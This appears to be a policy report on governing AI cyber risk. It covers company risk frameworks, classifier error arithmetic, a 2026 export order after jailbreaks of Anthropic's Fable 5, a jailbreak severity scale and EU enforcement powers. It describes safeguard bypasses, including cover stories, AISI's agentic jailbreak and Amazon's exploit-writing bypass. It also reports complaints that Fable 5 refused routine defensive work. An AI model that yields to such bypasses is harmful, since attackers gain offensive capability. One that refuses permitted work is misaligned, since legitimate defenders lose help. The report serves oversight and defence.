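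OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 for the EU Code and California's law. The framework has three cyber tiers, and the upper two closely match the "High" and "Critical" levels of OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*. Under the older framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

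The table shows OpenAI's tiers alongside Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. The wording of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind tiers comes from the comparison by Jackson and colleagues. The last column applies each tier to Alder's model.

| Company and framework | Cyber tier | What 6 of 10 would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Tier 2: substantial uplift to small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Whether an undefended network is "reasonably hardened" |
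| OpenAI, May 2026 | Tier 3: without human help, working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Little: the network was too easy to show this |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Whether taking over a network counts as destructive |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, 2025 | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How much harm would follow |

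In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version shown in the table. Its separate compliance framework, from December 2025, has cyber tiers that reflect how novel, persistent and automated an attack is.

None of these tiers contains a number that ten runs could confirm or refute, so three companies could obtain the same result and, in good faith, reach three different conclusions. OpenAI acknowledges that its decision rests on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some judgement is unavoidable, but the Code's requirement of measurable tiers would mean little if wording this open satisfied it. METR's eight-hour tier is easier to check, although the company still chooses the tasks.

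### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, compared twelve companies' published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (met to the highest standard), and firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

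Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have had much better frameworks without inventing anything new. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, the decision the Code leaves to them.

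The scores measure what companies wrote, so a firm with good practices but a short framework would score badly. A firm could also score well for having thresholds, even if it set them far too high. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company breaches the Code. The study assessed Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than its compliance framework. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The finding on risk tolerance is still hard to dismiss, because it applies to all twelve companies and a company that has not set a limit cannot show that a risk is below it.

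### Who should set the limit

Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that developers know their models best and that test methods change too fast for legislation. Events in 2026 support them. If a regulator had set its top tier in January as the ability to complete "The Last Ones", a model would have reached it by April. By November, the best models were taking over a much harder network.

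This is a strong argument for letting developers design and update the tests, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how much harm is acceptable. Alder knows more than any official about why four of its runs failed, but that knowledge does not help it decide whether strangers should bear an expected loss of €10 million a year. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that most cyber risk is involuntary and that the people exposed to it have little influence over those who create it.

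An outside body could therefore set the maximum acceptable risk and require developers to show that their models stay below it. When a test became too easy, developers could replace it without changing the limit. But the regulator would need a way to turn test results into an estimate of risk, and Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks for this.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain variable with several possible states, such as a model's level of skill, and each arrow means that one variable affects the probabilities of another. Researchers choose the starting probabilities from past data, published studies and expert opinion. When new evidence arrives, they update the variable it concerns and use the network to recalculate the probabilities of the others.

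A very small network with invented numbers shows how this would work for Alder. The model is either "capable", completing 60% of runs on average, or "limited", completing 20%. Before the test, experts think there is a 30% chance that it is capable. A capable model would complete exactly 6 of 10 runs about 25.1% of the time, and a limited one about 0.55% of the time. Bayes' rule gives

P(capable | 6 of 10) = (0.3 × 0.251) / (0.3 × 0.251 + 0.7 × 0.0055) ≈ 0.95

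The experts put the chance that an attack on a real company succeeds at 10% with a capable model and 2% with a limited one. The test result raises the estimated overall chance from 4.4% to 9.6%. Safeguards that stop four attacks in five would lower it to 1.9%. If a regulator had set the limit at 5%, Alder could release the model with these safeguards but not without them.

The initial disagreement matters much less than the 10% figure for real companies. A sceptic who started with a 5% chance that the model was capable would end up at 71%, and would put the chance of a successful attack at 7.6%, still above the limit. Doubling the 10% figure would nearly double the estimated chance of a successful attack, and a test on an undefended range cannot establish that figure.

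Jackson and colleagues illustrate their proposal with phishing. In their diagram, variables such as how well the AI writes and how well the company filters its email affect whether an employee opens a malicious message. An experiment by Heiding and colleagues provides some evidence for such a network. In it, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in messages from an automated AI system, about the same share as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing.

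Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative networks, and they acknowledge that nobody has a standard method for translating test results into probabilities. A network also needs constant maintenance, and some of the industry reports it would use may exaggerate threats to sell products. The method won't give regulators a reliable risk figure soon. It could still make conclusions easier to challenge, because an official who doubts Alder's conclusion could ask for the evidence behind the 10%, which is harder to do with a "holistic judgment". Jackson and colleagues accept that where to set the limit is a "societal, not statistical" problem.

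### Published promises in California and New York

The two American state laws rely mainly on what developers publish. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must also cover their internal use of models, and to report critical safety incidents. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

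Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, file disclosures and report safety incidents from January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

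*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has the power to write further rules. This difference from California could become important, because the office might use that power to make developers' frameworks more specific.

If both laws applied to Alder, state officials would mainly compare its conduct with its published promises. If Alder had promised identity checks for any model in the eight-hour tier and then skipped them, the officials would have a clear case. If it had promised only to consider safeguards "as appropriate", they would struggle to prove a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own promises may therefore encourage them to promise less. In the EU, a vague framework is a weaker defence, because the Act imposes the duty to mitigate whatever the company has written.

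The American approach is better for public scrutiny because researchers and journalists can read a framework published under SB 53 and notice when a company removes a threshold. Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets the full documents, but companies must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, a limit that CSET criticises.

An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law by itself; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York went ahead with its amendments three months later. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) noted that there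 was still no federal legislation on frontier models at that time.

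## Safeguards and restricted access

Whether the fictitious company Alder could release its model depended mainly on how much harm its safeguards would prevent. A safeguard is adequate if it keeps the remaining risk from attackers the provider has to expect within the acceptable limit. Whether it is adequate therefore also depends on the model. A filter that misses one harmful request in a hundred may be good enough for a model that can only write phishing emails, but not for one that can take over a company's network.

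A provider can reduce the capability by leaving material about hacking out of the training data, or by training the model afterwards to be worse at hacking. Jailbreaks cannot bring out an ability the model lacks, and someone who steals the weights gets no more help with hacking than a customer does, but defenders also lose the model's help.

The alternative is to keep the capability and restrict who can use it and for what. Anthropic took this approach with the two models it released in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, for selected organisations, are the same model with different safeguards, so someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have roughly the same capabilities as Mythos 5's users.

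### Refusals, filters, monitoring and vetting

In refusal training, the provider shows the model many harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless ones paired with useful answers, and adjusts the model's parameters until it treats new requests the same way. The model usually has no information beyond the conversation, so a cover story like the one the spies told Claude in 2025 can get it to help with a harmful request.

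A classifier is a separate and usually smaller AI model that checks requests, answers or both, and blocks any that look too dangerous. An input classifier can stop a request before the main model processes it, while an output classifier can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. An attacker has to get past the classifiers as well as the model's own refusals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls such a combination of imperfect barriers "defense in depth".

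The harder problem is deciding what to block. Anthropic published the four categories that it trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
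| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The second category covers much of security professionals' work. The line between the second and third categories also depends on what other models can do, so it moves whenever a competitor's model improves. The line is also hard to apply to a single request, because a classifier given only a customer's code can't easily determine whether the flaws in that code are hard to find.

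Account monitoring covers a customer's activity over a longer period, which makes it the best defence against an attacker who divides a break-in into small tasks that each look harmless. But it often detects misuse only after it has happened, and the provider has to store what its customers write. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days harms its relations with them. By May 2025, Anthropic was combining monitoring with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and a process for responding quickly to new ones.

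Under staged access, a provider first gives a model to defenders it has vetted, often with fewer filters. The public gets it later, with more filters, or not at all.

### When 99% is not enough

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests to a model is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. So only 99 of the 10,098 flagged requests, or about 1 in 100, are harmful. In general,

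harmful share of flagged requests = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of all requests that are harmful, t is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Because harmful requests are so rare, f matters far more than t here. A classifier that caught every harmful request would still be right only about once in 100 flags, but cutting f to 0.1% would make it right about once in 11.

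A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests can be very irritating for honest users. If a programmer's coding agent sends 200 requests in an afternoon and the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one request will be wrongly blocked.

Anthropic nevertheless compensates for its classifiers' errors by having them block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Per million requests, the classifier misses 0.1 harmful requests on average instead of 1, but wrongly flags about 40,000 more harmless ones. That is about 44,000 more wrongly flagged requests for each additional harmful request it stops. If each wrongly flagged request costs a user €1 in lost time, the stricter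 setting is worthwhile only if a missed harmful request causes more than about €44,000 of harm on average. A successful attack on a bank could easily cost more than that, but few harmful requests lead to one.

A refusal rate is a poor measure of safety by itself, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also gives models credit for answering harmless requests, and tests whether their refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques.

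The same arithmetic explains why providers monitor whole accounts. Over 100 requests, someone sending harmful ones will trigger about 99 flags, and an ordinary customer about one. If the errors are independent, an ordinary customer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of triggering ten. But a penetration tester's normal work looks like an attack, so it will also trigger many flags, and the provider needs information from outside the conversation to determine whether the work is legitimate.

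Vetting supplies some of that information. If it reduces the share of harmful requests to one in a million, only about 1 in 10,000 flagged requests will be harmful, and the filter will mostly obstruct the people the provider meant to help. This is a good reason to remove some filters for vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The provider then depends heavily on its vetting and on those users keeping their accounts secure.

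### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. In the month before the release, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards. The US government, AISI and private testers had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's documentation as showing that AISI developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer, agentic tasks within days.

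Researchers at Amazon, one of the companies with access to Mythos, then reported another way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the report, and on 12 June Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

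The directive took effect immediately. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, it shut both models down worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the shutdown affected even the NSA, which had been using the latest version of Mythos.

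The government has made little of its reasoning public. It described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS reports that several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5, and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the Amazon report convinced officials that jailbreaks would soon release the model's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic had warned of the damage those abilities could do.

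There is a respectable case for acting first and testing afterwards. On this view, it hardly matters that the flaws in the report were simple, because only the safeguards separated the public from the abilities of Mythos 5, and researchers had got past part of them within three days. A serious attack could not be undone, whereas Anthropic could switch a hosted model back on after a few weeks.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and added nothing to what attackers already had. It later found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company warned that recalling models for findings like this would halt almost all new releases, because every provider's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks.

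Anthropic objected to the procedure, not to the power to stop a release. Two days earlier, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to block or reverse releases that failed high safety standards. The letter contained no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic wanted a transparent process, set out in statute and based on technical facts.

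Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the report itself did not reveal a dangerous new ability. They are weaker evidence about the officials' real worry, which was what the same bypass would have done with code whose flaws only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but a report about simple flaws could hardly have exposed any. Trying the technique on harder targets would have settled the matter, but nobody has published such a test.

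The order also poorly targeted the danger the officials feared. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a German hospital's security team.

### Eighteen days later

On 26 June, the government allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again. According to GovConWire, they were American and operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of Mythos 5's users more than the filters on Fable 5.

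The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covered the old safeguards too, they were probably much better than the order implied. Riegler and colleagues note that lifting the controls came with conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity.

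The effect of the new classifier is less clear. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. For flaws this simple, the block may mainly change which model answers. The block matters more when the code contains flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

The new classifier flags more of ordinary users' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and some security professionals had already complained publicly that Fable 5 refused everyday defensive work. Former officials also criticized the episode. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called it an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the bureau that had stopped the two models was allowing exports of advanced AI chips to China.

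### A scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Soon after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four criteria and adds the scores to find the level.

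The table applies the criteria to the Amazon report. The last column is only an estimate from the public facts.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | The Amazon report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Available tools or weaker models can do the same | Greatly speeds up the work of experts | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or types of attack | Low to medium: several flaws, but one kind of task |
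| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try | Probably high, because the request was simple |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public or very easy to find | Probably high, if several companies found bypasses within days |

Under the draft, scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, so the Amazon report would have received a rating of CJS-0, however simple the request and however easy it was to find. If the technique also worked on flaws beyond other models' abilities, its high scores for ease and discoverability would have raised the rating considerably. The scale would have shown both sides that they mainly disagreed about whether the technique worked on such flaws, which can be measured, but it would not have ended the dispute in June.

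The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what other tools can already do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before any other tool could find it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Expected harm is a product of several factors, but the scores for the criteria can be added if each extra point stands for a multiple of the level below. Adding points then amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit" but does not say how large the multiples are.

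Assessors may raise a rating above the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model had produced details of a critical unknown flaw in widespread software, or if the provider had no quick fix. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed a different set of criteria for assessing jailbreaks: universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, how widely it can spread, and depth. Depth means whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long agentic task. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for depth, which is a weakness when the most dangerous abilities appear in runs that last for hours.

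Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale but raise a more basic objection, that developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. In June, Anthropic would have been judging its own case, and it put the severity at zero. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and let researchers publish after a fixed period. Computer security has had a similar arrangement since 1988. CNAS would give part of this job to CAISI and the NSA, which would reproduce each attack and try it on other companies' models.

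The June order did improve one reporting channel. Anyone may now send Anthropic a cyber jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and may publish it after agreeing on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons remains much more secretive, and they attribute the difference to government pressure.

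By November the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a system for grading jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The system resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which companies use to rank software flaws. A common score would make companies' reports easier to compare, but it does not address Barton-Cooper and Gleave's objection as long as developers score their own models.

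### Who gets the restricted models

Anthropic's access programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April 2026 with a preview of its Mythos model. The company said the preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and did not plan to make it generally available. The case for starting with large technology companies is that their repairs protect people who never use the model. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a dentist's office benefits as soon as it installs the update.

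OpenAI used a similar arrangement in June, but as a temporary step. Nextgov reports that, after talks with officials, the company limited three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners while it tested them. OpenAI called this preview the best route to wider availability and said that government reviews of access should not become the long-term default. A preview gives partners access before the public, whereas Glasswing lets them keep abilities that the public may never get.

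A programme with a few trusted partners leaves out most defenders, including small security firms, volunteers who maintain open-source software and most organisations outside the United States. Even official bodies have had trouble getting access. ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5, and Nextgov describes a difficult rollout to an important American cybersecurity agency. Large companies pass the vetting most easily and can best afford other defences, but a small software maker whose product runs in hundreds of clinics may need the help more.

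Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, argued in June that restricting models hurts defenders most. He said powerful models would spread anyway, so export controls restricted only "organizations that desperately need to test their systems and code". Some evidence supports him. Criminals can turn to other models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking the safeguards of two of four leading models cost under $300 each, while those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

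But Jenkins's argument assumes that the alternatives are as good as the restricted model. In that case defenders could use them too and would lose little. If the alternatives were worse, the restriction also kept a more capable model from attackers. In June, Mythos 5 was probably well ahead of anything a criminal could download. By November, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three cyber ranges, so restricted access had given Mythos 5's users a lead of roughly five months.

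Whether restricting access for those months was worthwhile depends on how many important flaws the vetted organisations repaired in that time. Defenders who were left out had no head start, because they got an open-weight model of similar strength at the same time as criminals did. It would be sensible to widen access steadily during such a period, starting with the maintainers of the most widely used software, because its flaws put the most people at risk.

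### A pause on releases

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which postpones the capability itself, whereas the pause on general release only limits who can use it.

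The pause implies that Anthropic no longer thinks its filters are good enough for it to release its next models publicly. As a model becomes more capable, each harmful request that gets through can do more damage, so a filter that was adequate for Fable 5 may be inadequate for its successor even if it catches the same share of harmful requests.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. But the company was also facing growing criticism from AI safety researchers and advocates who had once been its closest allies, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, so investors apparently did not expect it to cost the company much.

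The pause is voluntary, so Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough, and its competitors may release similar models in the meantime. In his essay, Amodei also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and for blocking the training or deployment of models that become more capable without corresponding improvements in safety.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

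Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

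They also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and both companies coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings unsettled the markets.

When researchers find a flaw in one program, they can usually keep it secret for a few weeks or months while the maker prepares a patch. When the flaw is in widely used cryptography, banks, governments, software companies and many others have to replace the affected cryptography, which may take years. Withholding the attack methods gives them time, but it also prevents outside cryptographers from judging how urgent the change is.

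Restricting the findings does not stop other users from asking a model to find the same weaknesses, so both companies are strengthening their commercial and internal models' safeguards against helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Anthropic's classifier categories treat research tests of common cryptographic protocols as low-risk work, much of which Fable 5 should allow. Testing whether a website has set up its encryption correctly is very different from attacking the underlying mathematics, but requests between the two may be hard to classify.

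The secret may not last long, since two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months and acknowledge in the statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Both had planned to replace their own cryptography several years from now, but they now plan to do so by the first half of 2027 and to finish critical systems sooner.

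## How officials examine and restrict models

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses. A government that does not want to depend on voluntary disclosure needs the power to see what a company knows about its model, to test the model, and to stop the company from offering it. Few governments have all three powers. The UK's AISI tests some of the most advanced models in the world but cannot require companies to hand over documents. The US Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to take two models offline in June, but such orders were designed for other purposes.

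| | To see | To test | To stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding requests for documents and information | Evaluations with compulsory access to the model | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| United States (federal) | Voluntary, apart from general powers such as consumer-protection investigations | Voluntary, by the NSA and CAISI | No power designed for AI models |
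| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Voluntary, by AISI | AISI has none |

### Documents first

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. A provider may let its lawyers reply but remains responsible for what they send.

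The AI Office might notice that the Model Report from Alder, a fictitious company, contains only five of the ten runs on the cyber range, plus the two that ran out of tokens. It could ask for the rest, and for the internal messages in which Alder's staff discussed whether the model had reached the tier, provided it needed them to assess compliance.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request. The Act's Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. The panel has 60 independent experts, mostly academics, who serve 24 months at a time, according to the European Commission.

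### Access to the model itself

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself, since the company may not have run the necessary tests. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The first is to check compliance, but only where the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate a systemic risk at Union level, in particular after the Scientific Panel has issued a formal alert, and here the AI Office does not have to request documents first. In both cases it must consult the European AI Board, on which the member states sit.

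The Act mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company could have argued for months about what that covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) removes much of the doubt by stating that access may include the model's weights, the servers that host it, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, supported such broad access in its comments on the draft.

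Many of the tests described earlier would be impossible or misleading if evaluators had only ordinary customer access. With the weights, they can train the model further or check how easily someone could remove its refusals. They could do this on the provider's own servers, which would avoid creating a second copy in Brussels that thieves could target.

The regulation also lets the Commission set minimum requirements for speed and throughput. Without them, a provider could grant access but limit it so much that the test would be close to useless. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens. If a provider limited evaluators to 10,000 tokens a minute, one such run would take about five days, and ten runs in a row would take about seven weeks.

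Another provision allows the Commission to have the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' work. This serves the same purpose as the Code's limit on storing outside evaluators' test runs. But it also makes it harder for the company to notice when an intruder or a careless evaluator does something dangerous with an unprotected model. The regulation allows the measure only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

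The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the Scientific Panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contract with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically disqualify experts who have had such a contract, which is probably wise. Christoph (2026) warns in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and a strict ban could exclude many of them. Providers may object to an expert's appointment but cannot veto it.

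### Orders and fines

Article 93 contains the power to stop a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request a provider to

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
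- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

These are requests in name only, since the Commission can fine a company for not complying. The first item on the list oddly leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. As a result, the Commission could tell Alder to improve a poor copyright policy right away, but would apparently have to evaluate Alder's model before requiring it to strengthen weak safeguards against hacking. The third and most drastic item has no such condition, so on a literal reading officials could withdraw a model more easily than they could demand a filter for it. The opening words, "where necessary and appropriate", should prevent most of that, because withdrawal is hard to call necessary when nobody has tried a filter.

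A company can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. For a model already on sale, a binding promise to add identity checks within two weeks may protect people sooner than a contested decision.

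The Commission's quickest option is an interim measure, which can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open. The case must be urgent and involve a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. Providers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the office has to act in time if it objects, and for an open-weight model even a day's delay may be too long.

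The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover below €500 million could pay more than 3%. The same maximum applies to companies that intentionally or negligently break the Act's rules, fail to answer a request for information properly, refuse access for an evaluation, or disobey a measure. The law has no lower tier for withholding information or access, although Christoph describes one with a 1% maximum. A single maximum is sensible because some companies would hide a bad test result if the maximum fine for hiding it were only a third of that for the violation it revealed.

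A fine of three per cent of a year's sales is about 11 days' revenue. A company that expected to earn more than that by releasing a model a few weeks early might accept the fine, so the power to restrict the model matters more for such a company.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see the documents behind the findings, although only its outside lawyers and experts may see some of the confidential ones. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

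### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office has held these powers since 2 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the Office's first requests for information went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Ana Maria Constantin reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

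Sending requests widely has advantages over waiting for a scandal. In May, Christoph recommended that the AI Office ask every signatory of the Code to show how it was meeting its commitments, so that officials would find gaps before companies began to treat them as normal. A company also has less reason to see a routine request as an accusation.

European testing has so far relied on voluntary access. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the AI Office's powers began, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The three-month wait for Mythos 5 that followed was therefore a delay in carrying out an offer. ENISA could not have used Article 92 to shorten it, because that article gives its powers to the AI Office and the Commission. ENISA supports the Commission's cybersecurity staff, so its results on Mythos 5 and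 GPT-6 Astra may still help the AI Office decide where a compulsory evaluation would be worthwhile.

The European Commission (2026) presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July, meant to increase the EU's own capacity to evaluate models. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she said action was urgent because a major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, but an AI model can produce an exploit in minutes or hours for little more than the cost of the computing power.

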